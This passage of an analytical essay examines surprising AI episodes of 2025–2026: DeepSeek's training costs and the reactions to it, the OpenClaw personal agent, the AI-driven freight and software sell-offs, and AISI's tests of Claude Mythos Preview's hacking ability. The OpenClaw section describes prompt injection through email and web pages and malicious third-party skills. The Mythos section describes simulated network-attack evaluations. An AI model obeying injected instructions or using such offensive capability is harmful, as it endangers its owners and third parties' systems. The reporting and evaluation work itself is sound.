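Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are several hundred times higher than $5.6 million. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million. OODA Loop's summary of their analysis gives about $1.3 billion for the servers, so the estimate is fairly loose. Amodei's figure of $1 billion does not confirm it independently, because he used SemiAnalysis's description of the chips and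 said he could not be certain it was true. High-Flyer also used some of the chips for trading, and DeepSeek could use them for later models. Charging the whole $1.6 billion to V3 would therefore be as misleading as treating $5.6 million as its development cost.

The fairest comparison is between final training runs. Amodei says that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considers the better model, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. Many people instead compared the cost of V3's final run with American firms' total spending, which is in the billions, and got a ratio in the hundreds.

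OpenAI may also have unwillingly borne part of the cost. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say these came from ordinary web pages and that DeepSeek did not add them on purpose. Outsiders cannot easily settle this from the published weights. The dispute continued in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale, and China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless.

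### Small, or only little known

DeepSeek had around 150 employees in January 2025, half as many as OpenAI had when it released ChatGPT. But Amodei guesses that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek. DeepSeek also had a rich owner, and Patel and colleagues report that it offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. A team with an ordinary start-up's budget could not have done the same work.

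DeepSeek was little known to investors and the public, but SemiAnalysis had been writing about it for months. Amodei told ChinaTalk that many of the people it shocked had not been following the technology and had missed the earlier steps. DeepSeek counts as an unexpected actor because most officials and investors were not watching it, though specialists were.

### A thin lead or an expected price cut

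Many commentators concluded that America's lead was thinner than it had seemed. The Washington research institute CSIS took this view in *A Dual Disruption and the Constant of Surprises*, which describes DeepSeek as a challenge in training AI models, where the United States had consistently led. It quotes the economist Olivier Blanchard, who called the release probably the largest positive productivity shock in the history of the world. The dates give some support to the view that the lead was thin. R1 arrived four months after o1-preview, and Amodei estimated that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older.

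Amodei argues that V3 was in line with the existing decline in training costs. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, so he would have expected an equally good model to cost three to four times less by then. He also thinks V3 was worse than Sonnet, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in cost, so a model of its quality could have cost eight times less than Sonnet without beating the trend.

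The conclusion depends on both guesses. Cunningham and colleagues found a slower rate for GPT-2-level models, about two and a half times a year. At that rate, the expected saving over the same nine to twelve months is a factor of two to two and a half, or four to five after Amodei's correction for quality. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was slightly ahead of trend with the correction and well ahead without it. Amodei has an obvious interest in playing down a competitor, but even the calculation least favourable to him makes V3 only two or three times cheaper than expected, which is impressive engineering but far less than a hundredfold leap.

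A cost curve can be used to estimate when someone will be able to build a model at a given price, but not who will build it. Amodei stresses that no Chinese company before DeepSeek had been the first to demonstrate such a saving. An investor who correctly expected cheaper models, but assumed they would come from California, might still have had to rethink which firms would profit from them.

*Why DeepSeek shouldn't have been a surprise* (Choudhury, Balasubramanian and Xu, 2025) argues that management theory could have predicted a challenger of this kind. In the theory of disruptive innovation, a newcomer sells a cheaper product that falls short of the best but is good enough for many customers, while established firms concentrate on their most demanding ones. V2 fits this description well, but R1 fits it less well because it was about as good at mathematics as the best model then available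 to the public. The theory's larger weakness is that it doesn't predict when a challenger will appear. Someone who predicted in 2023 that a cheap challenger would inevitably appear would have been right whether it arrived in 2024 or 2030. That prediction might persuade a firm to avoid long contracts with a single supplier, but an investor could not have used it to decide to sell Nvidia in January.

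Observers also disagreed about what would happen next, and their predictions could be tested. Amodei and Patel and colleagues both thought DeepSeek had caught up with o1 quickly because reasoning models were new and the first improvements were cheap. They expected the gap to widen as the leaders spent more. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the best American models. This estimate is DeepSeek's own and rests on benchmarks, but it gives no sign that the gap had widened much in fifteen months.

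### Bans, privacy orders and chips

Governments reacted to the app within days. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, and in late January the security firm Wiz found one of its databases, which included chat histories, exposed on the internet. The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek on 24 January, before the market fell. The administrative office of the House of Representatives soon told congressional staff they were not authorized to use it for official work. Texas banned it from state government devices on 31 January, and Taiwan restricted its use by public bodies the same day. Australia banned it from federal government devices on 4 February, and several South Korean ministries blocked it that week.

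Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek on 28 January and ordered it on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data. The authority had taken four months to act against ChatGPT but acted ten days after R1's release, probably because it had already worked out how privacy law applied to a chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads in mid-February, and the app returned to Korean app stores in late April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

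All these measures concerned the app or the use of DeepSeek at work, and none could withdraw the weights. Microsoft soon offered R1 through its own cloud service, and the search company Perplexity ran it on servers in the United States and Europe. Hosting the model there addresses most of the worry about data going to China, but it does not necessarily remove the political censorship that users had noticed in R1's answers.

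Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and also a positive development because it might let firms get the same result for less money. The harder question for his administration was whether to keep restricting chip exports. One could argue that the controls had backfired because scarcity had made Chinese engineers more inventive. Amodei replied that the controls were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, which he expected the most powerful systems to need, rather than tens of thousands, and that smuggling millions would be very hard to hide. Mok adds that DeepSeek itself named a lack of computing power as its main constraint. The controls were also slow to take effect, because Washington did not ban the H800 until October 2023, a year after the first rules, and Chinese firms bought large numbers of them in the meantime.

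The American government then tightened its controls on chip exports to China and later loosened them. In April 2025, eleven weeks after the market fall, it began to require licences for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia was still selling to China. In July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the considerably stronger H200. DeepSeek came up throughout the debate, but trade negotiations with China and Nvidia's lobbying also influenced these decisions, so it is hard to attribute any of them to DeepSeek alone.

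### What lasted

Nvidia's shares were back at their price before the sell-off by June 2025, despite falling again in the spring because of tariffs and the H20 restrictions. In July, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. The fear behind the sell-off, that cheaper training would reduce the demand for chips, turned out to be wrong. Amodei had argued at the time that AI companies would spend any savings on training better models.

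The growth of Chinese open-weight models lasted much longer. Before R1, the best-known open models came from Meta. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that by December 2025 Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family in the world, and no American or European open model was as good as the best Chinese ones. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025. Gordon thinks R1 pushed OpenAI and several Chinese firms to release open models, though Alibaba was already doing so before R1 and would surely have continued. Despite the Chinese models' benchmark results, their adoption in the West is limited because many companies refuse to use them, even on their own servers.

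DeepSeek no longer stood out among these firms. In December 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked its V3.2 second among open models, just behind Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, and Understanding AI called V3.2 "solid but not exceptional". V4 followed in April 2026, priced at about an eighth of what OpenAI charged for its leading model. This time share prices moved most in Hong Kong, where two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors fell more than 9 percent.

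## OpenClaw: one programmer's AI agent, from November 2025 to late 2026

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, had built a business-software company up to nearly 80 people, sold his shares and burned out. One day in November 2025 he left some AI coding agents running on his Mac and was annoyed that he could not check on them from his phone. He described the problem to a coding model, which wrote a relay that carried WhatsApp messages to the Mac and back. In a talk summarized by the newsletter The AI Corner, he said this took about an hour.

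Steinberger put the code online in late November under the name Warelay, and by early January he had renamed it Clawdbot. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, complained about the name. He changed it to Moltbot on 27 January, then to OpenClaw three days later because he disliked Moltbot.

He had spent weeks trying to explain the program on social media without much success, but in January it became popular. Users of GitHub, the site that hosts the code, can give a project a star, which is roughly a public bookmark. OpenClaw gained 25,000 stars in a single day, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Willison (2026) reported 196,000 stars and 600 contributors in mid-February, less than three months after the first version, and by 2 March the project had 247,000 stars. Most of the technology industry had not heard of OpenClaw in December, but it took centre stage at Nvidia's annual conference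 in mid-March (Vanian, 2026, *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it "the next ChatGPT".

### What one person added

OpenClaw relies on an AI model made by someone else, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The user connects the model and sends OpenClaw messages through an ordinary messaging app. OpenClaw passes each message to the model along with notes from earlier conversations and a list of things the computer can do. The model may answer in words or request an action. OpenClaw performs the action, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. Users can also add "skills", which are folders of written instructions for particular tasks.

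Steinberger's main contribution was combining these parts. He let the agent use nearly everything its owner could, including email, calendars and files. It kept notes between conversations, although early versions lost context so often that users had to explain themselves again every few days. It also ran all the time and looked for work about every half hour, so it could start a conversation itself. Fortune (2026) reports that it checked on Steinberger after surgery, which he had not explicitly programmed it to do.

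A single programmer had done something similar before. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It used GPT-4 to break a user's goal into smaller tasks and work through them using web searches and files. AutoGPT quickly became the top trending project on GitHub, but it often repeated the same task because it could not remember having done it. It was also expensive to run. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per thousand tokens of input and 6 cents per thousand of output, so an agent that read 6,000 tokens and wrote 500 at each of 50 steps would have cost $10.50, possibly without finishing anything. The excitement had faded by that October, though Richards's company still raised $12 million that month.

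OpenClaw had much the same design as AutoGPT. It worked better mainly because the large laboratories had improved the models. AutoGPT was therefore a misleading precedent in January 2026. Anyone who remembered it could have guessed that another lone programmer's agent would become famous, but would also have had good reason to dismiss the new one as a fad.

### Would a large firm have released it?

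In a March 2026 interview with the news agency AFP, carried by Dawn, Steinberger said OpenClaw "couldn't have come from those big companies" because they would have worried too much about what could go wrong.

Large firms were already selling agents when Steinberger made this claim. *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a retrospective on the Spanish technology site Xataka, names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent among them. Claude Code could run commands on the user's own machine, though by default it asked for permission first. ChatGPT Agent worked on a virtual computer that OpenAI controlled. Both firms were clearly willing to let a model take actions, so the claim is too broad. But neither had offered an always-running agent with the owner's passwords and few restrictions, and on that narrower point Steinberger is probably right. A company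 with hundreds of millions of customers would have to answer for any files its agent deleted, whereas Steinberger gave his program away under a licence that disclaims liability.

OpenClaw posed serious security risks. An agent that reads email and web pages may find instructions a stranger has hidden there, and models cannot reliably tell these from the owner's requests. This attack is called prompt injection, and it does more damage when the agent has more access. Xataka reports that at one point 42,000 copies of OpenClaw were exposed on the internet. One of the project's maintainers warned people who could not use a command line to stay away from it.

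Steinberger told AFP he had left installation difficult so that people would stop and read about the dangers. This didn't work for long, because other people began charging to install it. In China, a remote installation cost around 100 yuan (about $14) and a home visit up to 1,500 yuan, according to Macao News.

Skills written by strangers were another worry. Xataka cites an audit by the firm Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12 percent. Steinberger complained that the press had reported 20 percent, and said his team had scanned all 67,000 skills and found about 0.3 percent to be malicious. That is about 200 skills, so the two counts differ much less than the percentages do. By then the catalogue had grown more than twentyfold, and the project had begun working with the scanning service VirusTotal. Neither percentage measures how many people installed a malicious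 skill.

### Moltbook

On 28 January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. Their posts about religion, philosophy and inventing a private language spread widely, and Elon Musk called the site the very early stages of the singularity.

Much of this was staged. Moltbook at first couldn't check whether a poster was an AI, and a journalist got in by copying the commands that agents used. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, who found the site's database open, counted 1.5 million registered agents belonging to 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. Steinberger thought people had driven much of the activity to create stories. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that AI systems can themselves be unexpected actors. Meta still acquired it on 10 March, six weeks after it opened.

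### How firms and the Chinese state responded

OpenAI hired Steinberg on 15 February, less than twelve weeks after his first version. He had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also contacted him personally. *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that he wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which would need access to the newest models and more thought about safety. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that the program went to an independent foundation with OpenAI's support.

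China's industry ministry warned about OpenClaw's security risks in February, before the craze there had peaked. Fortune (2026) reported that on a Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install OpenClaw. Around 11 March, the authorities restricted its use on office computers at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Some universities reportedly banned it too. On 11 March, people were queueing for it at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing.

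Meanwhile, local governments were offering money to people who built on OpenClaw. Weijin Research's *China is Devouring OpenClaw Raw* describes a reward of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) for a single manufacturing project. The rewards and the restrictions had different targets. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) notes that a new five-year plan, published that same month, called for AI throughout the economy. The restrictions covered the places where a leak would hurt the state most.

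The ministry's warning came within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular, and the restrictions about a month later. After ChatGPT's release, China took nearly nine months to bring binding rules into force. This comparison makes the later response look better than it was, because telling state employers what to keep off their computers takes much less work than regulating an industry, and it didn't help the retirees in the queue.

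Anthropic's response hurt OpenClaw most. Many users ran it on flat-price monthly Claude subscriptions. An agent that checks for tasks every half hour does so about 1,440 times a month, even if its owner never writes to it. Tech Buzz China Insider estimates that such agents use 10 to 50 times as much computing as an ordinary chat. On 4 April Anthropic stopped covering this use under its subscriptions, so users had to pay for it separately. Steinberger said he had about 24 hours' notice and that he had been wrong to tune the program so closely to one firm's models.

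### How far it fell

By early April, the business of installing OpenClaw had turned into a business of removing it, Taipei Times (2026) reported. By September, a Chinese outlet was calling the program a "relic of the past", according to Capelouto (2026) in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*. Capelouto blames the difficult installation and the cost of tokens for the decline. The most detailed figures come from *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), which reports that visits fell from a peak of 28.8 million to 14.2 million in April and to under 10 million by late August. The article describes these as visits to the GitHub page in one place and to OpenClaw in another, so they are only a rough guide to the trend.

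The article's figure for new stars at the peak cannot be right. It gives an average of 5,900 a day in February and March, or nearly 350,000 over the two months. Willison counted just over 114,000 stars at the end of January, and Snyk's *openclaw*, a page on a site that tracks software packages, shows about 354,000 in mid-April, so the average was at most about 4,000 a day. By late August the project was gaining around 800 stars a week, a fall of roughly 97 percent even from the corrected peak. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because a user can star a project only once.

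Downloads are harder to interpret. Developers usually install OpenClaw from npm, a public library of software packages, which counts every download. One of the figures below comes from DepScope, another tracking site, and those for May and July come from Steinberger's talk.

| Time in 2026 | Weekly npm downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Over 1.5 million | 凤凰网 |
| Mid-April | 1.6 million (a moving average) | Snyk |
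| Late April | 1.1 million | DepScope |
| May | 835,000 | The AI Corner |
| Around July | 4.7 million | The AI Corner |
| Late August | Back to the level before the boom | 凤凰网 |

The first four rows are consistent with each other and with reports in April that downloads had halved. The last two seem to contradict each other, but both could be true because npm counts downloads rather than people. OpenClaw states that the project published 106 releases in 230 days, or about three a week, so someone who installed every update would be counted about three times a week. The project then published nothing for almost seven weeks before version 2.0 on 30 August, which would have stopped those repeat downloads even if nobody had given up the program. The July record is an equally doubtful measure of users. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, describes a week in which downloads of another agent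 jumped at least thirtyfold and then fell straight back, probably because of automated traffic.

Public interest in OpenClaw collapsed, but the number of people still using it in September is unknown. Development continued, and 933 people contributed to version 2.0, although Steinberger complained that AI had written many of the contributions. Some enthusiasts had moved to Nous Research's Hermes Agent, a similar free program that was gaining nearly 9,000 stars a week.

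### What outlasted the program

By November 2026 most large AI firms had their own personal agent. Xataka lists products from Perplexity, Nvidia and Google, two from Xiaomi and LG that use OpenClaw's code, Meta's agent Muse, and OpenAI's "dots", which run around the clock on OpenAI's servers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May his company was testing a version internally. OpenClaw made these firms change their plans, which is enough to support the weak claim.

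The strong claim needs evidence that they would not have built such agents anyway, and there is reason to think they would have. OpenAI had launched Operator, an agent that used a web browser, a year before OpenClaw became popular. Forristal reports in *The AI graveyard* that OpenAI later closed Operator as a separate product and moved its features into ChatGPT. Steinberger probably made personal agents arrive some months earlier and showed that people liked using them through a messaging app. Phoenix also credits his ideas for the growth of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which Sam Altman said had 20 million active users in August. That overstates his role, because Steinberger was already using Codex to write software before he started OpenClaw.

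OpenClaw led to few lasting rules. The Chinese measures were warnings and instructions to particular institutions, not a general law on personal agents.

It is still unclear whether people use agents habitually. Xataka's writer has run one on his own hardware since he first tried OpenClaw, but he is an enthusiast. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* cites data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that people open Muse almost as often as ChatGPT or Claude but spend less time in it. They may be handing it a task and leaving, or they may have less use for it.

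## The share sell-offs of February 2026 and the former karaoke company

On 12 February 2026 Algorhythm Holdings, a small company in Florida, announced that its freight software was helping customers handle 300 to 400 percent more volume without a matching increase in staff. The company used to sell karaoke machines as The Singing Machine Company and rebranded as an AI logistics firm in 2024. By the end of the day the Russell 3000 Trucking Index had fallen 6.6 percent, C.H. Robinson 15 percent and Landstar 16 percent, while Algorhythm's shares had risen 30 percent. The Straits Times' *‘Level of paranoia is Category 5’*, a Bloomberg report from that day, put Algorhythm's market value at $6 million.

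The selling spread well beyond American trucking. TechRadar's *Tens of billions of dollars wiped out from household name brands* reports that shares fell 13 percent at the Swiss freight company Kuehne + Nagel and about 4 percent at the American drug distributors McKesson and Cardinal Health.

The investment bank Lincoln International's *AI in Transport & Logistics* cites the Wall Street Journal for the usual figure for the total loss, about $17 billion across the transport sector in one session. The $17.4 billion that also circulates is probably the same estimate before rounding. The sector lost nearly 3,000 times Algorhythm's market value and about 10,000 times its sales in the latest quarter it had reported, which were $1.7 million (Algorhythm Holdings, 2025). Lincoln International puts the company's value at under $3 million, which would roughly double the market value ratio.

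Some of the loss had other causes. The Nasdaq 100 fell 2 percent that day, and gold, silver and cryptocurrencies dropped too. C.H. Robinson's shares had already been falling. *Freight Stocks Got Rocked* (2026), from the trade newsletter FreightCaviar, first attributes a one-day loss of $4.8 billion at C.H. Robinson to Algorhythm, but later gives the same figure as the loss over five days, in which the shares fell nearly 21 percent. By those figures, about $3.2 billion of the loss came on 12 February.

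### What Algorhythm had to show

C.H. Robinson and Landstar are largely freight brokers. A broker finds a truck for a company with goods to move, and keeps the difference between what the shipper pays and what the trucker charges. Much of the work is phone calls and emails, so software that did it for almost nothing would be a serious threat.

Algorhythm's software, SemiCab, pools loads from several shippers so that a truck can carry goods both ways. The company claimed that each user could manage more than 2,000 loads a year, against an industry benchmark of about 500 per broker. That is an increase of about 300 percent, so the example supports only the bottom of the advertised range. The comparison may also overstate SemiCab's advantage, because a planner who arranges repeat shipments for a few large manufacturers has an easier job than a broker who must find a truck for a one-off load.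 FreightCaviar quotes a freight forwarder who objected that the company assumed every load would be free of problems.

The evidence came from the company's own customers in India, including Procter & Gamble's Indian business, Asian Paints and Bajaj Electricals (Algorhythm Holdings, 2026). According to FreightCaviar, SemiCab handled thousands of loads a month, while C.H. Robinson managed more than 100,000 shipments a day. If "thousands" means 5,000, SemiCab handled 60,000 loads a year, fewer than C.H. Robinson handled in a day, and 30 people could have done all the work at the claimed productivity. The Wall Street Journal reported that Algorhythm had not yet signed any large American customers. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the productivity figure.

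Algorhythm had already launched Apex, the American version of the product, in 2025. Three days before the sell-off, Algorhythm Holdings' *SemiCab Demonstrates More Than 70% Reduction in Empty Trucking Miles* (2026) publicized a white paper that made another large claim. The surprise on 12 February was almost entirely the investors' reaction. When Nvidia's shares fell a year earlier, investors were at least reacting to a strong model that anyone could test.

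### The rest of the month

Software shares fell first, in the week after Anthropic released a tool for legal work. The Peak's *AI scare trades are officially the market trend of 2026* (2026) reports that 164 software, financial and asset-management companies lost $611 billion in market value that week. But The Irish Times' *AI hype meets software reality in bloody week for stocks* (2026) reports that the decline had begun months earlier. The S&P 500's software and services index had fallen by a quarter since October, and Salesforce had lost about 40 percent of its value before the tool appeared.

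Shares in wealth managers also fell the next week, after the financial-technology firm Altruist introduced a tool that draws up tax strategies. On 11 February shares in the property companies CBRE and Cushman & Wakefield began their steepest one-day falls since 2020, with no clear trigger. Investors feared that companies with fewer employees would rent less office space. CBRE's chief executive, Bob Sulentic, replied that any such effect would be long-term.

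On Sunday 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario about AI and the economy, which the firm called a thought exercise. IBM's shares fell 13 percent the next day, their worst day in two decades, according to the newsletter Opening Bell Daily. The scenario may have contributed to the fall, but IBM also had a more specific problem. Anthropic had been promoting Claude as a way to modernize programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still depend on, and IBM sells the mainframe computers that run much of this code. The business channel CNBC covered Anthropic's claims that Monday. Daily share prices cannot separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of those claims.

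### Why a small risk can cost a sixth of the price

A share price can fall a long way even if nobody expects lower profits this year. Take a firm that earns $100 million a year, with profits growing 4 percent annually. Investors discount future profits at 8 percent a year, because they would rather have the money sooner. They also think there is a 1 percent chance each year that a new competitor will wipe out the profits for good. If D is the current annual profit, r the discount rate, g the growth rate and h the yearly chance of a wipeout, the firm is worth about

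P = D / (r − g + h).

That comes to 100 / 0.05, or $2 billion. If investors raise h from 1 to 2 percent, the value drops to 100 / 0.06, or about $1.67 billion, a loss of 17 percent. The expected life of the profits halves from 100 years to 50, but the chance that they survive the next ten years falls only from about 90 percent to 82 percent. Roughly nine-tenths of the lost value comes from profits more than ten years away.

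With these numbers, h needs to rise by only about 0.9 percentage points to cause a 15 percent fall like C.H. Robinson's. Companies whose profits are further in the future are even more sensitive to h. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates that about three-quarters of the value he models for OpenAI and Anthropic comes from cash flows after year ten, compared with about 60 percent in this example. The AI companies whose products frightened investors would also be worth much less if investors doubted how long their lead could last.

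### Were investors calculating or panicking?

On one reading, investors made roughly this calculation in February. They had learned that AI could do more office work than they had assumed, so they marked down firms that sell office work. The share price falls on 12 February partly fit this reading. C.H. Robinson, Landstar and the broker RXO fell between 15 and 20.5 percent, while J.B. Hunt and XPO, which run large truck fleets, lost about 5 percent each. A panic about everything connected with trucks would have hit the two groups more evenly.

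MSCI's *Markets in Focus* notes that analysts' forecasts of software companies' short-term earnings rose throughout February, while Marquette Associates' *A Bug in the Software* (2026) reports that estimates of their longer-term growth had started to decline. The valuation example predicts this combination, although analysts may have cut their long-term estimates because the shares had fallen. Lenders were also worried, and Marquette Associates describes falling prices for loans to software companies. A lender has less reason to care about profits in the 2040s than about whether the borrower can repay within a few years, so some of the fear was about much nearer trouble than the example describes.

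Investors also distinguished among software firms. In *2016 vs 2026 SaaS Crash*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) found that shares in companies growing faster than 20 percent a year had risen since January, while shares in slower ones had fallen. The formula alone would suggest the opposite, because the same increase in h lowers a fast-growing firm's value more. Investors must have thought that AI mainly threatened the slow growers, unless they were just moving money into whatever was doing well.

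Investors may instead have sold before examining the news closely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fall in software shares "illogical", though he sells AI chips and would hardly want customers to think of AI as destructive. An Algorhythm executive told reporters, "People are looking for an excuse to sell, and maybe this was it." FreightCaviar also blames trading algorithms that react to headlines, but gives no data on who sold.

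If investors were reacting rationally on 12 February, it is hard to say what they had learned. They could already have worked out from the previous week's software sell-off that AI might threaten brokers, and a press release about loads in India added very little. The best explanation is probably that many had not thought about the threat. Bloomberg reported that investors had treated transport as "AI-resistant" and bought transport shares as a refuge from falling technology shares. The announcement may have made them check that assumption. Ariel Rosa, an analyst at Citigroup, doubted that Algorhythm would be the company to disrupt freight, but thought it fairly likely that somebody would eventually try.

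That explains why the shares fell, but not why they fell so far in one day on such weak evidence. It also does little to explain the fall in drug distributors' shares. The software decline is easier to justify, since it took months and investors were responding to products that people could use.

### Two event studies

An event study estimates how a share normally moves with a benchmark, then treats any unexplained movement around a news date as the effect of the news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this method to the COBOL episode. Shares in eight technology firms that probably earn income from old computer systems, including IBM, fell 6.4 percent more than expected over the three trading days centred on 24 February. Shares in sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies fell 2.6 percent.

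The first group's larger fall supports the rational reading, but the second group's is hard to reconcile with it, because banks pay to maintain these old systems and cheaper modernization should help them. The study also scored how prominently each firm's official filings mentioned old systems, but this score did not reliably predict how far the firm's shares fell. Investors seem to have sold a recognizable category of company without looking closely at how exposed each one was.

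The result also depends heavily on one day. If the window starts on 24 February instead of the 23rd, the eight firms' unexplained fall shrinks from 6.4 percent to 0.9 percent. IBM's 13 percent drop accounts for about 1.6 percentage points of the 6.4. The study is, by its own description, exploratory, and it covers no trucking companies.

A broader study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), looks at 29 releases of frontier models. It ranks American companies by an "AI beta", which measures how strongly their shares had moved with AI use over the previous 13 weeks. By the fifth trading day after a release, the high-ranked companies had beaten the low-ranked ones by about 1.7 percent on average, or 0.9 percent after adjusting for other known influences on share prices. Investors therefore seem to sort likely winners from losers when a leading laboratory releases a model,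 but the typical effect is small. C.H. Robinson lost nearly nine times as much in one day after a press release from a company with no leading model.

### What happened to the companies

C.H. Robinson had a good year. MarketBeat's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that adjusted earnings per share rose 15 percent in the first quarter, but most of that quarter fell before the sell-off or soon after it. The third quarter is better evidence of how the company did after the sell-off. Profit rose from $163 million to $198 million and revenue rose 29.5 percent, according to RTTNews' *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income* (2026).

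Some of the revenue growth probably came from higher freight rates, which a broker mostly passes on to truckers, but higher rates do not explain the profit as easily. C.H. Robinson also told investors that it had used AI agents and other tools to raise the number of shipments each employee handled by more than 50 percent since the end of 2022. This is the company's own figure, like Algorhythm's, but it covers a far larger business. It suggests that AI may help the large brokers at least as much as their challengers, provided competition does not force them to pass the savings on to customers.

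These results rule out a rapid collapse, but not the slower decline in the valuation example, where almost all the damage comes after year ten. Share prices would not show whether that decline is happening either, because a truck shortage unrelated to AI pushed up freight rates during 2026. The Dow Jones Transportation Average is an especially poor guide. Bloomberg Law's *Avis Stock Collapse Sparks Drop in Dow Transports It Lifted* (2026) describes how the car rental firm Avis, then nearly a fifth of the index, lost about 68 percent in two days in April and pulled the index down 12 percent.

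Software shares stayed low for longer. Stocktwits' *IGV ETF Logs Worst Quarter Since 2008 Crisis* (2026) reports that from January to March the main software fund had its worst quarter since the financial crisis, and that Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday each lost over 30 percent. Software shares began to rebound in April. *Software selloff* (2026), by the broker Saxo, lists several pressures besides AI, including worries about private lenders and higher oil prices after a shock in the Middle East. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show how much damage investors expected AI to do to software, and the rebound doesn't prove that they changed their minds.

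Algorhythm gained more from the sell-off than it had from its software. Its shares rose about 3.6-fold in the days that followed, according to FreightCaviar's *The War Begins*. On 23 February the company announced that it had drawn another $9.5 million from an existing financing facility, more than the company had been worth on the morning of 12 February.

Algorhythm Holdings' business grew from a very low base. Its revenue had slipped to $1.4 million in the last quarter of 2025, which investors did not know in February. Revenue then rose to $2.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, when the company lost $5.4 million, and to $3.0 million in the second. The new contracts it announced were in India. In May it had not yet begun to earn revenue from Apex in the United States and Europe, though it expected to, and in July it wrote of "interest" there without naming a customer. By August it was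 promising to cut costs and looking at other companies to buy.

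## Claude Mythos in April 2026 and the models that followed it

Anthropic was already one of the best-known AI companies when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but the model's skill at finding flaws in software was a surprise. Less expected companies, including a maker of phones and electric cars, followed with cheaper models. The question is how long a new capability stays with the laboratory that has it first.

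A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. Security researchers look for flaws so that developers can fix them, and they often build an exploit, a working demonstration, to prove a flaw is serious. Criminals and spies also find flaws and build exploits, but they do it to attack systems. Mythos Preview could do both without human help, including on tasks that would take a professional days.

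Anthropic therefore limited the model's initial release to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes Project Glasswing, a security-testing alliance with other companies, including rival laboratories, which Anthropic announced at the same time. The aim was presumably to let the people who maintain important software fix its flaws before anyone else had a model that could find them.

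### What the AI Security Institute measured

Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for how dangerous a restricted model is. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that governments wanted independent verification. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview and had been testing the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare the model with its predecessors.

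AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One consists of short tasks in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The longer test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was next best, averaging 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

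The simulated company had nobody defending it, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and could not say how it would do against good defences. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens and results were still improving at that limit.

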